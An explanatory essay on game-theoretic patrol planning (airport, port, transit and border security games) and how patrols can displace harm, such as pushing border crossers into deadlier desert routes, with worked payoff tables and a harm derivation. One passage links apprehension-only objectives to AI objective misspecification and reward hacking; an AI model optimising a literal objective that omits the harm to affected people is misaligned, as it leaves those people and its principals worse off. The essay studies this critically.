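# Patrol allocation against adaptive opponents when harm is displaced rather than prevented

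## How patrols are planned as a game, and what it means for harm to move

A security game is a mathematical model for deciding where to send patrols when there are too few to cover every place and the other side can watch them and respond. One player, the defender, is the patrolling force, such as airport police or park rangers. The other, the attacker, is whoever that force acts against. The term "attacker" is used for terrorists, poachers and migrants, but it fits migrants badly, so "crossers" is a better name for people who cross a border.

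Researchers in artificial intelligence developed most of these models, and since 2007 several agencies have used them in the field, at airports and ports, on flights and trains, in wildlife parks and on a border. If police put their checkpoint on the same road every Monday, an attacker can learn to avoid that road. Choosing locations at random with equal probability would make patrols less predictable, but it would send as many to an empty terminal as to a full one. A security game also randomizes patrols, but it sets the probabilities according to what each target is worth and where the attacker would go next.

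The difficult part is working out where the attacker would go next. Someone who meets a patrol may give up or may do the same thing elsewhere, perhaps with worse consequences for themselves or other people. Whether a patrol plan accounts for those consequences depends on what its designers told the software to maximise.

### The parts of the game

Later papers mostly take their definition of a security game from *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). The defender has a list of targets, such as terminals or flights, and a smaller number of patrols. A target's coverage is the probability that it has a patrol. Each target has four payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad an attack there would be for the defender and for the attacker, with and without a patrol present. Only the payoffs at the attacked target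 count, so if the attacker hits one terminal, it makes no difference to either player whether another terminal had a patrol.

The main reason for this simplification is computational. With 100 targets and 10 patrols, there are about 17 trillion ways to assign the patrols, which is too many to score separately, but four numbers per target are manageable. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) adds the usual restriction that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker there.

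The defender moves first and commits to a random pattern. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, though not where tonight's patrol will be, and then picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after a model of two competing firms in which one moves first. Committing openly can help the defender. An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* gives a small example in which a leader who moves at the same time as the follower gets a payoff of 3. If the leader instead commits openly to the action that looks worse, the payoff rises to 4, because the follower switches to a reply that suits the leader better. Committing to a fair coin toss between the two actions raises it to 4.5.

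The standard solution is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender commits to the best random patrol pattern available, and the attacker responds optimally. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker is assumed to choose the one that is best for the defender.

### A two-target game by hand

Kiekintveld and colleagues print sample payoffs for a single target. Call it A, and add a less valuable target B with invented numbers.

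| Target | Defender, patrol present | Defender, no patrol | Attacker, patrol present | Attacker, no patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −20 | −10 | 30 |
| B | 0 | −5 | 0 | 10 |

The defender has one patrol and spends a share *c* of its time at A and the rest at B. An attacker at A wins 30 if the patrol is absent and loses 10 if it is present, so the attacker expects 30(1 − *c*) − 10*c* = 30 − 40*c*. The patrol is at B for the remaining 1 − *c*, so the attacker expects 10 − 10(1 − *c*) = 10*c* there. The two are equal when *c* = 0.6, which means the patrol spends 60 percent of its time at A and 40 percent at B. The attacker then expects 6 at either place.

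To see why the defender wants this, it helps to try other splits.

| Patrol's time at A | Attacker expects at A | Attacker expects at B | Attacker chooses | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | A | −7.5 |
| 59% | 6.4 | 5.9 | A | −5.25 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | either | −5 at A, −3 at B |
| 61% | 5.6 | 6.1 | B | −3.05 |
| 100% | −10 | 10 | B | −5 |

Raising the share of time spent at A from 50 to 61 percent cuts the defender's expected loss by more than half. About half of that reduction comes in one step, between 59 and 61 percent, when the attacker switches from A to B. Beyond that point, extra time at A is wasted because the attacker has already left. The solution therefore includes the attacker's switching between listed targets, and the defender's best plan uses it to steer the attack to the target where the defender loses less.

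Larger games work the same way. One of the algorithms from Kiekintveld and colleagues first covers the target the attacker would most like to hit, until the next most attractive one is equally tempting. It then covers both until a third is just as tempting, and continues this way until the patrols run out. Any target still less tempting than those gets no coverage. An and Tambe describe a patrol plan with a similar logic for fourteen stations on the Los Angeles Metro. Two of the stations had a lot of recorded crime. The plan also gave heavy coverage to four stations next to them, because the model predicted that thieves would expect police at the two and move over.

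The result in the 60 percent row is somewhat doubtful because the attacker has no reason to prefer either target, and the equilibrium relies on the assumption that the attacker will choose the one that is better for the defender. This assumption matters a great deal in a two-target example by Tambe, Jain and colleagues in *Game Theory for Security*. The attacker's payoffs are the same at both targets, and one patrol splits its time equally between them. The defender expects to gain 5 if the attacker picks the first target and to lose 5 if the attacker picks the second. The usual answer is that the defender can shift coverage slightly, as in the 61 percent row, so that the attacker strictly prefers the target that is better for the defender.

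That is correct, but it makes the plan depend on a very slight preference by the attacker. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all leader-follower games where the best commitment is truly random, the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself and worse for the leader. The paper also points out that close to such a commitment, a follower who errs only slightly can do the same damage. At 61 percent, an attacker who mistakenly goes to A gives up half a point and lowers the defender's payoff by another 1.7.

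Many later models allow for attackers' mistakes. The US Coast Guard's port patrol system uses quantal response, a model in which attackers choose better options more often, but not always. Facing the 60–40 split, such an attacker would choose each target half the time, and the defender should expect to lose 4. The sudden jump in the table also becomes gradual, so that a little more coverage at A sends a few more attackers to B. This is probably a more believable model of how poachers and thieves move, since they act often and plan less than terrorists do.

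These calculations take the payoffs as given. The solver steers attackers towards B because somebody entered a loss of 5 there and a loss of 20 at A. That is sensible if the figures cover everyone an attack would hurt, but if they cover passengers and omit the people who live next door, the solver will push harm towards those neighbours. Anyone assessing a real system therefore has to check which places, people and harms the defender's payoffs include.

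Korzhyk and colleagues stress that the deployed games are not zero-sum, meaning that the defender's loss is not simply the attacker's gain. This matters when the "attacker" is someone crossing a border, because a zero-sum game would count an injury that person fears as a benefit to the defender, an objective few agencies would publicly defend.

### Giving up and going elsewhere

Deterrence means an opponent gives up the act because of the patrol, while displacement means the opponent changes something about the act in response and carries on. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police analysts, distinguishes changes of place, time, method and target. A burglar may try the next street, wait until the patrol has left, force a window instead of using an open door, or switch from houses to shops. The guide also includes a change of offence, for which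 the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) gives the example of pickpockets who take up shoplifting once police patrol the crowds.

These kinds of displacement often occur together. Hamilton-Smith's *Anticipated Consequences* describes offenders who leave an area because of new street lights and then change their method to suit the new area. His list, which goes back to work by Reppetto in 1976, also includes new offenders who take the place of those the police have removed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats this as replacement rather than displacement, which is reasonable because nobody has changed their behaviour to avoid a patrol.

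Crime can instead fall near a patrolled area, or near any other preventive measure, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Hamilton-Smith reports that after a university put cameras over three of its car parks, crime fell in a fourth that the cameras did not cover. The suggested explanation is that thieves assumed the cameras covered it too.

Displaced harm is any harm caused by displacement, including harm to the person displaced. A border crosser who walks through a desert to avoid a patrol and collapses there has suffered displaced harm, as has a family whose house a burglar chose because police were on the next street. Displacement can also make crime less serious, as when robbers turn to petty theft, which criminologists call benign displacement. They call the reverse malign displacement.

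The analysis below relies mainly on the diversion share, which is the fraction of those leaving a patrolled route who take another route instead of giving up. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the hypothetical example of a project that removes 100 crimes from one area and adds 50 in another. If crimes stand in for offenders, the diversion share is one half. The guide correctly counts a net reduction of 50 crimes, but total harm would still rise if each displaced crime did more than twice the harm of the ones it replaced.

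In the standard security game, the diversion share is always one. The attacker can only choose among the listed targets, and the attack probabilities must add up to one, so the attacker must attack something even if every target offers a loss. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) keeps this convention in a game where attacks destroy targets over several rounds. The convention is a little strange because the same literature often discusses deterrence. For example, Kiekintveld and colleagues describe the mere possibility of an air marshal on board as a powerful deterrent, but their model does not let attackers choose not to attack.

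The model lacks an outside option, the choice not to act at all, with a payoff of its own. The value of this option strongly affects how many patrols it takes to deter an attack. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game could walk away with 0. Attacking under the 60–40 split still yields 6, so the attack goes ahead, and making both targets unattractive would take one and three-quarter patrols. If walking away were worth 7, the same split would deter the attacker completely, and seven-eighths of one patrol would be enough.

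The airport and its police are the same in both cases. Only the attacker's alternatives differ, and patrol logs don't record them. Any real population will include people with very different alternatives, so the diversion share will normally fall between zero and one, and it has to be measured.

Some models let the attacker choose not to attack. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018) compares two versions of such a game. For one range of values, the attacker always attacks in the first version. In the second, the defender puts more effort into every vulnerable facility, which deters the attack entirely and leaves the defender better off than in the first.

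### Three ways to lose track of the harm

A patrol plan can go wrong about displaced harm in three separate ways, and they call for different repairs.

A patrol model may leave out how the attacker responds to the patrol. A planner who sees attacks at A and assumes they will stay there will keep the patrol at A all day and expect the payoff of 5 for a covered attack, but the attacker goes to B and the defender loses 5. Security games are designed to prevent this mistake, and they do when the attacker moves between listed targets, but they can still miss other responses. A model cannot represent a poacher who starts coming at night if its targets are places with no hours attached, or one who stops coming if it has no outside option. Fixing this requires better evidence on how attackers behave, including their payoffs, which the defender has to estimate to predict what they will do.

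The model may instead predict the response correctly but give the resulting harm no weight. Suppose an attack on an unguarded B also does 30 points of damage to people left out of the payoff table. On the official payoffs, the 61 percent plan is better because it loses 3.05, while the 59 percent plan loses 5.25. When the additional damage is counted, the 61 percent plan loses 21.35 and the 59 percent plan still loses 5.25. More data on attackers would not have helped, because the model correctly predicted where the attacker would go in both cases. The error is in the value assigned to an attack at B.

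The remaining possibility is that the harm moves outside the mapped area. If the attacker can expect 8 at a place C in the next police district, and only 6 at A or B, the attacker goes to C. The defender's records then show no attacks, just as they would if the attacker had given up crime. EUCPN makes a similar point about pickpockets, who may switch to a method or area that the responsible police department doesn't monitor.

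Evaluators can look for displaced crime across a wider area, but Hamilton-Smith notes that the larger the area and the more offences they include, the harder it becomes to tell displaced crime from ordinary fluctuation. An outside option in a model is also not necessarily harmless, because an attacker who chooses "not attacking here" may commit another crime somewhere else.

AI safety researchers call the trouble with B objective misspecification, a gap between what people tell a system to maximise and what they want, or should want. According to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, even a subtle gap can give unacceptable results when a system optimises the literal specification rigidly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) offers a test of whether the written objective ranks outcomes in the same order as the true one. The 59 and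 61 percent plans fail this test. A stronger optimiser does not help either. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about limited resources, an agent whose fixed objective covers only some of what its principal values will leave the principal worse off than at the start.

Deployed security games are good evidence on this question because their designers had to write the payoffs down. Readers can check a payoff table, whereas a police chief's priorities are hard to inspect, and a commander can always claim afterwards to have considered the neighbours. Many of the tables, or the formulas behind them, are published, but some of the most consequential are not. For example, the US Federal Air Marshal Service keeps secret how it rates the risk of individual flights.

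## A border patrol model that rewards only apprehensions

The US Border Patrol has too few agents to watch every stretch of the land border, and people who cross between the official ports of entry can see where the agents are and go elsewhere. *Online Learning Methods for Border Patrol Resource Allocation* (Klíma, Kiekintveld and Lisý, 2014) models this problem as a small game and tests several ways of playing it in computer simulations. The same researchers published a second version in 2015. Neither version was tested in the field, but both are simple enough to show exactly where the danger of the crossing enters the model and where it does not.

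Both papers differ from earlier security games in how the defender learns. Terrorist attacks are so rare that experts have to guess the attacker's payoffs. US border agents make hundreds of thousands of apprehensions a year, so a patrol planner could in principle use those records to estimate where people cross and update the estimate as the crossers adapt.

### The 2014 game

The border has eight zones, and the defender has one patrol. In each round, which might stand for an hour or a day, the patrol goes to one zone and ten crossers each choose a zone. The patrol catches everyone who chose its zone, and everyone else gets through. The defender tries to maximise apprehensions, which count the same in every zone.

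The zones differ only for the crossers. Each has a base value, which stands for the benefit of getting across there, less costs such as smugglers' fees and the time and difficulty of the terrain. From this the model subtracts the probability of meeting the patrol times a penalty for being caught. With *v*ⱼ for the base value of zone *j*, *c*ⱼ for its coverage and *p* for the penalty, a crosser expects *v*ⱼ − *pc*ⱼ. (The paper itself uses *c* for the base value.)

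Klíma and colleagues simulated several kinds of crosser. The simplest kind chooses zones with fixed probabilities, regardless of the patrol. The adapting kind knows how often the patrol has visited each zone, and each round it moves half of its probability to the zone that now looks best.

The patrol knows much less, because it sees only the zone it is in. If it keeps returning to the zone where it has caught the most people, it will not notice when traffic moves, so it has to spend some time in zones that look empty. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while paying for every pull.

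One method the researchers tried, sliding-window UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each zone by its average catch plus a bonus, which is larger for zones the patrol has rarely visited. The patrol goes to the zone with the highest score. Only the most recent rounds count, so old traffic patterns drop out of the average. Garivier and Moulines analysed this method in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008). They also proved that if a method learns a stable pattern at the best possible rate, its losses grow almost in proportion to time when the pattern changes abruptly.

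EXP3, the other main method, does not assume that traffic is stable, even for a while. It keeps a running estimate of how many people the patrol would have caught in each zone had it always been there. If the patrol visits a zone a tenth of the time and catches one person, EXP3 credits the zone with ten, to make up for the rounds when nobody was looking. The planner sends more patrols to zones with more credit, but in a fixed share of rounds, 70 percent in the tuned version, it picks a zone completely at random.

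Each figure below is the percentage of crossers caught, averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Patrol method | Crossers who never change | Crossers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Random zone each round | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| EXP3, tuned | 15.13% | 16.58% |
| Sliding-window UCB, tuned | 16.28% | 28.98% |

Random patrol catches one crosser in eight, however the crossers behave. Against crossers who adapt, the sliding-window method catches more than twice as many. In a run with 100,000 attempted crossings, it makes about 29,000 apprehensions, compared with 12,500 for random patrol.

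Oddly, the patrol does better against people who adapt than against people who don't, probably because the adapting crossers all use the same information and move towards the same zone. After three rounds in which one zone looks best, they choose it with a probability of at least seven-eighths, and a patrol that finds the zone catches nearly the whole group. Real crossers use different smugglers and have different destinations, so they would probably spread out more.

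There are other reasons not to read 29 percent as a forecast. The researchers chose the settings that did best against adapting crossers, then reported results against the same kind of crosser. The best settings were also the largest bonus and the longest window they tried, so better settings may lie outside the range they tested. Apprehensions also fell during the run as the crossers learned.

### Where the desert comes in

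*Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games* (Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld, 2015) keeps the eight zones and makes the payoffs more explicit. The defender gets 1 if a crosser chooses a patrolled zone and 0 otherwise. The crosser gets the zone's value if the patrol is elsewhere, and that value minus 0.5 if caught.

In the paper, a zone's value might represent how much people would want to cross there if they faced no risk of capture. They would rather cross near a city than make "a dangerous crossing over miles of open desert". The danger therefore lowers the desert's value to the crosser, which helps the planner predict how many people will go there. But the defender's payoff is 0 both when someone walks through a suburb unseen and when someone dies of heat on the way.

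Suppose, for illustration, that there are two zones, a city zone worth 0.9 to a crosser and a desert worth 0.6. If the patrol spends a share *c* of its time near the city and the rest in the desert, a crosser expects 0.9 − 0.5*c* near the city and 0.1 + 0.5*c* in the desert. The two are equal when *c* is 80 percent. At 79 percent, everyone crosses near the city and the patrol catches 79 percent of them, but at 81 percent, everyone crosses in the desert and it catches only 19 percent. A planner who wants to maximize apprehensions will therefore keep *c* just below 80 percent, and crossers will keep using the safer route near the city.

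That is a good outcome, but it happens only because the planner wants people to go where the patrol is. Suppose the planner has slightly misjudged the desert's value, which is really 0.65. The switching point drops to 75 percent, so a patrol that spends 79 percent of its time near the city sends everyone into the desert. The planner's score falls from 0.79 to 0.21. It would have fallen by the same amount if the second zone had been another suburb worth 0.65, because the score counts only arrests.

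Errors of this size also matter in the paper's own simulations. When the planner's estimates of the zone values were off by up to 0.15 or more, a patrol plan based on them eventually caught fewer people than random patrol. Klíma and colleagues responded with four hybrid methods, which start from an expert's estimates and use EXP3 to correct for errors in them. The best hybrid keeps three versions of the estimates alongside EXP3 and in each round follows whichever has the highest estimated score so far. Over 1,000 rounds, about three years of daily patrols, it did better than EXP3 in the first half and about the same by the end. With twenty zones and only two patrols, though, EXP3 alone caught almost twice as many people as the plan based on imprecise estimates, and the hybrids did worse than EXP3.

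All of this work helps the planner predict how many people the patrols push into the desert, but the planner's objective doesn't penalize pushing them there. The paper leaves the defender's "action preferences" to future work, but that phrase could refer to the cost of sending agents to remote places as easily as to crossers' safety.

### Nobody can stay at home

In both models, every crosser must choose a zone. The diversion share is therefore always one, as in the standard security game, and no amount of patrolling deters anyone from crossing.

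Adding a stay-at-home option worth 0 to the 2015 model would change very little. The penalty for capture is only 0.5, so a zone worth more than that is still worth trying even if the patrol never leaves it. The simulations draw the eight zone values at random between 0 and 1, so the chance that all of them fall below 0.5 is 1 in 256. To represent deterrence, somebody would have to estimate how much people value staying at home compared with crossing, and apprehension records don't contain that information.

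If the number of people trying to cross is fixed, maximising apprehensions is a reasonable way to reduce successful crossings, because each extra person caught is one fewer who gets through. But if patrols deter some people from trying, apprehensions and successful crossings can fall together. Suppose 1,000 people would use a route where the patrol catches 10 percent of them, so 100 are caught and 900 get through. If raising the chance of capture to 50 percent deters 900 people, the patrol catches 50 of the remaining 100 and the other 50 get through. A planner who counts only apprehensions would prefer the first patrol, even though it lets 850 more people through.

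The percentage caught avoids this problem, and an earlier simulation used it. Predd, Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, built that simulation for *Using Pattern Analysis and Systematic Randomness to Allocate U.S. Border Security Resources* (2012), a study sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security and cited in the 2014 border paper. The simulated smugglers never give up, but they avoid a site and choose another if patrols have stopped more than 30 percent of the crossings there in the past month.

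The RAND researchers had some evidence for this assumption. Officials near San Diego and in the Rio Grande Valley told them that smugglers often moved to less guarded sites and kept crossing. The researchers also cite interviews with cocaine smugglers, 63 percent of whom said they would continue even with a 50 percent chance of interdiction. Both suggest a high diversion share among professional smugglers, but they are weaker evidence about migrants deciding whether to leave home. The study lists possible deterrence as one of three reasons to randomise patrols, but its simulation could not test for it.

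RAND also left out terrain, arguing that smugglers' preferences for certain zones would give the patrol more to learn without changing the basic trade-off between using old information and gathering new. That is reasonable for a study of how patrols learn. But anyone using the simulation to choose between patrol plans would need to include terrain, because it is a large part of why some crossings are deadlier than others.

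Later models of border and perimeter patrol give opponents different choices but keep detection or interception as the goal. In *Adaptive Policies for Perimeter Surveillance Problems* (Grant, Leslie and colleagues, 2018), searchers maximise the number of intrusions they detect, and intruders arrive at fixed average rates without reacting to the search. In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026), the patroller minimises the expected time to discover an attacker, wherever the attack takes place.

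*A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (Darlington, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2022) does allow deterrence. Its smugglers can send anything from nothing to a full load to each location. But the amount they send to a location depends only on how often the patroller is there, so goods held back from one location are never sent to another. The diversion share is therefore zero by construction, whereas in the Klíma models it is one. The patroller's payoff counts the contraband and the cost of travelling between locations.

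### A thousand crossers

The invented numbers below illustrate how much the diversion share matters. A real calculation would need recorded deaths at the border and estimates of how many people use each route.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 crossers, 800 go near a city, where the risk of death is 1 in 10,000, and 200 go through desert, where it is 1 in 500. Expected deaths are 0.08 on the city route and 0.4 in the desert, or 0.48 in total. New patrols then drive 600 people off the city route. If half of them give up and half take the desert, 200 people still cross near the city and 500 cross the desert. Crossings have fallen by 30 percent, but expected deaths have risen to 1.02.

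| Share of the 600 who take the desert | People crossing | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patrols | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 0% | 400 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 430 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 700 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.62 |

Deaths rise if more than 5 percent of the people who leave the city route go through the desert instead. Each person who leaves the city route removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and each who takes the desert adds a 1 in 500 risk. The break-even diversion share is the city risk divided by the desert risk.

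The possible loss is also much larger than the possible gain. Expected deaths would fall by only 0.06 if all 600 gave up, because the route they left was fairly safe, but would rise by 1.14 if all 600 switched to the desert. The Klíma models can represent only the second case, since nobody in them can stay at home, and their objective would score it the same as an outcome with equally many arrests and no deaths.

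### Which patrols raise total harm

The example takes the diversion share as given. A model of how people choose can predict it, and the usual one is the logit, a standard form of quantal response. If *q*ⱼ is the share of people who choose option *j*, then

*q*ⱼ = exp(β(*v*ⱼ − *pc*ⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β(*v*ₖ − *pc*ₖ)).

The denominator sums over every option, including staying at home, which has no patrol. The parameter β measures how strongly people respond to differences in value. When β is large, nearly everyone takes the best option, and when it is zero, they choose at random.

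A small increase in coverage on route *j* makes that route less attractive. Its share falls at the rate β*pq*ⱼ(1 − *q*ⱼ), and the share of every other option *k* rises at the rate β*pq*ⱼ*q*ₖ. Now let *h*ₖ be the expected harm to one person who chooses option *k*, with zero for staying at home. Average harm per person is *H* = Σ *q*ₖ*h*ₖ. Multiplying each change in share by the harm of that option and adding them up gives

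d*H*/d*c*ⱼ = β*pq*ⱼ(Σₖ *q*ₖ*h*ₖ − *q*ⱼ*h*ⱼ − (1 − *q*ⱼ)*h*ⱼ) = β*pq*ⱼ(*H* − *h*ⱼ).

The sign depends only on the last bracket, so extra patrols on a route raise total harm if that route is safer than the average choice and reduce it if the route is more dangerous. The average includes people who stay at home.

In the example, suppose 200 more people considered the journey but stayed at home. Average harm is then 0.48 deaths among 1,200 people, or 1 in 2,500. The city route is safer than this average, so patrols there increase deaths. The logit also reproduces the earlier result exactly, because people who leave the city route divide between the desert and home in the ratio 200 to 200, a diversion share of one half.

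Patrolling the desert has the opposite effect. If patrols drive 150 of the 200 people off that route, the logit predicts that 120 will cross near the city and 30 will stay at home. Crossings fall by only 3 percent, which would look like a failure compared with the 30 percent achieved on the city route, but expected deaths fall from 0.48 to 0.19.

The same steps show what a planner interested in apprehensions would do. If *A* is the share of people caught, Σ *q*ₖ*c*ₖ, then

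d*A*/d*c*ⱼ = *q*ⱼ(1 + β*p*(*A* − *c*ⱼ)).

This expression does not include *h*. When patrols are sparse on every route, *A* and *c*ⱼ are both close to zero and the value of another patrol is roughly *q*ⱼ, so the planner starts with the busiest route. People who care about their own safety tend to crowd onto safer routes, where more patrols raise total harm. As coverage there grows, the bracketed term shrinks because each further patrol drives away some of the people it would have caught. This limits how many patrols the planner adds, but for reasons unrelated to deaths.

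The formula for harm assumes that the extra patrol is new rather than moved from another route. If the planner moves it from the desert to the city route, deaths rise because people leave the safer city route and because the more dangerous desert route becomes easier to use. A harm term can be added to the objective in several ways, but it would have to account for both effects to work.

### What the result depends on

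When people leave a route, the logit spreads them over the remaining options in proportion to how many already choose each one. Economists who study mergers have examined this assumption closely because they need to know where a shop's customers would go if it raised its prices. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) defines the diversion ratio as the fraction of customers leaving one product who switch to a particular substitute. In a plain logit, this ratio is the substitute's market share divided by the combined share of everything except the first product.

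For a border, the answer therefore depends on how many people the modeller counts as having stayed at home. If that number is 200, half of the people who leave the city route cross the desert instead. If it is 3,800, 5 percent do, and patrols on the city route do not change expected deaths. If the modeller counts 99,000 adults in the sending towns as possible crossers, the share drops to 0.2 percent and the same patrols appear to save lives. The border and the crossers are the same in all three cases, and most of those 99,000 adults may never have thought of leaving.

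Someone who has already travelled to the border probably sees another route as a much closer substitute than going home. Allen, Dobbin and Morten (2019), in *Border Walls*, estimated these responses separately for the 548 miles of barrier that the US government built between 2007 and 2010. They found that the elasticity of route choice with respect to cost was 13.8, so a 1 percent rise in the cost of a route cut its use by very roughly 14 percent. They estimated an elasticity of 0.4 for the choice between migrating and staying in Mexico, where proportional substitution implies 1. Under proportional substitution, the wall would have appeared to reduce migration by about twice as much as they found.

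The amount of deterrence is less certain than those figures suggest. The 2019 draft of the paper by Allen and colleagues put the reduction in migration at about 46,000 people, or 5 percent of the decline between 2005 and 2015. The current National Bureau of Economic Research abstract gives 300,000, or about a third of the decline. Both versions find that migrants changed their routes, but their estimates of how many stayed at home differ by a factor of more than six.

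A modeller can relax the assumption by grouping the routes, so that people who leave one are more likely to take another route (a nested logit), or by letting people differ in what they care about (a mixed logit). The comparison between *H* and *h*ⱼ then no longer holds in general. The break-even rule from the example still holds, because it uses only the diversion share, the risk on the route people leave and the average risk on the routes they move to, however these are calculated.

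The diversion share still has to be measured, even with a better model. Conlon and Mortimer find that small changes in a model's form can greatly alter how many people it predicts will choose the outside option, even when its estimate of price sensitivity barely moves. Two border models could therefore give the same estimate of how many people a patrol drives off a route but different estimates of how many of them go home. Conlon and Mortimer also show that different interventions move different people, so a diversion share measured for a wall may not hold for a patrol.

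The derivation also assumes that the harm of each crossing stays fixed when patrols change. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border*, a study of fencing in Arizona, concludes that the fence lengthened migrants' journeys and raised their risk of death. Patrols could also raise the risk if people avoided them by taking longer paths or hiding further from roads. In the example, if the desert risk rose from 1 in 500 to 1 in 400, expected deaths after the city patrols would be 1.27 instead of 1.02, partly because the 200 people who had always used the desert would face the higher risk too. Agents in the desert may also find people who would otherwise have died, in which case patrols there would save more lives than the formula predicts.

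## Airports, flights, ports and trains

The Klíma models were run only in simulation, but by the time they appeared, several US agencies had worked with other security games for years. The police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) started using ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and which terminals to search with bomb-sniffing dogs. The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS, which assigns marshals to international flights, in October 2009. The Coast Guard began planning boat patrols in the port of Boston with PROTECT in April 2011. By 2012 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department was trying out TRUSTS, which schedules ticket inspections on the city's trains.

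Researchers at the University of Southern California worked on all four systems. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe ARMOR and IRIS in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. Shieh, An and colleagues describe the Coast Guard's system in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, and Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2012) describe the fare inspections in *TRUSTS*.

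| System | Who set the payoffs | What the payoffs measure | Targets | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Airport security experts | Possible damage, chance of interception, passenger numbers, cost of buildings, publicity for the attacker | Roads into the airport; eight terminals | A grid of hours and places for checkpoints or dog teams |
| IRIS | Air Marshal Service | A confidential risk score | Individual flights | A tour of flights for each marshal, ending in the home city |
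| PROTECT | Risk analysts under contract | Economic damage, injuries and deaths | Infrastructure in the port | A start time, a route and a task for each area on it |
| TRUSTS | The designers, from the ticket price and the fine | Ticket sales and fines | Riders on each route and train | A sequence of inspections on trains and in stations |

### What went into the payoffs

ARMOR's experts gave the designers confidential formulas that turn each day's conditions, such as passenger numbers, into payoffs. The experts also had to estimate the attackers' payoffs. They could enter several types of attacker, for example a 20 percent chance of a well-funded group and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. They could also allow for an attacker who gains publicity even when caught.

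A planner who underestimates the harm from every attack by the same factor will probably still put checkpoints in about the right places. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) multiplied every loss to the police by four, and the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. Leaving out harm at only one place, such as a hotel beside one of the roads, is more serious because it changes how that road compares with the others.

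IRIS needs far more payoff values. In one test, a week had 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 values. The designers instead asked the user to rate attributes that many flights share, which reduced the entries to 114. Jain and colleagues suggest that a flight's risk score might reflect how many passengers are on board and whether the plane crosses densely populated areas. If the confidential formula includes the second factor, IRIS counts people on the ground as well as those on the plane.

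PROTECT's payoffs are easier to follow. For each target *i*, the analysts set a reward *R*ᵢ for stopping an attack and a penalty *P*ᵢ for failing to stop it. A patrol *j* has some chance *A*ᵢⱼ of stopping an attack there, which is higher if the crew stays longer and zero if it never visits. The Coast Guard's payoff from an attack on target *i* during patrol *j* is then

*G*ᵢⱼ = *A*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢ + (1 − *A*ᵢⱼ)*P*ᵢ.

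In an example from Shieh and colleagues, the reward is 150 and the penalty is −50. A brief check that works half the time is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50. A longer check of the same target is worth 100 in their sample table, which implies it works three-quarters of the time.

| Patrol | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief checks of areas 1 and 2 | 50 | 30 | 15 | −20 |
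| Longer check of area 1, brief check of area 2 | 100 | 60 | 15 | −20 |
| Brief checks of areas 1, 2 and 3 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

Targets 1 and 2 are in area 1, and the other two areas have one target each. The first patrol is never worth sending, because the second does at least as well everywhere. Of the other two patrols, one guards area 1 better, but only the other guards area 3.

The attacker's payoffs in this table are the defender's payoffs with the signs reversed. The real Boston game, with nine patrol areas, was also zero-sum, an assumption that Shieh and colleagues call a first step. The analysts' figures for deaths and damage therefore also served as a guess at what terrorists want. Still, PROTECT's payoffs include deaths, which the border models leave out.

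A fifth system, GUARDS, was meant for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects more than 400 US airports. It chooses which of hundreds of security activities to run, because the agency cannot run them all the time. In 2009 Pita, Bellamane and colleagues reported in *Security Applications* that an initial version was being tested at Pittsburgh and LAX. A later overview by Jain, An and Tambe, *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, still describes it as under evaluation at an airport the agency would not name.

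### Attackers who leave the list

In most security games, the attacker must attack one of the listed targets, but in ARMOR's checkpoint game the attacker can choose a road or "none". In one set of simulations with ten targets and two types of attacker, a second checkpoint was enough to make one type choose "none". When only that type was present, the police scored the same with ARMOR's schedule as with a purely random one.

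That score is the same whether an attacker deterred by dogs inside the terminals goes home, attacks the crowd outside the doors, tries a smaller airport or sends a parcel bomb. IRIS covers a much longer list of targets, so it can account for an attacker who switches from one flight to another, but not for one who stops targeting planes.

PROTECT uses the same logit formula as the border example, but the attacker's only options are the targets in the port. There is no "none" option for not attacking, although Shieh and colleagues mention in a footnote that patrols may deter an attacker altogether. The designers set β at 1.5, from a range that fitted what Coast Guard experts told them about attackers' behaviour.

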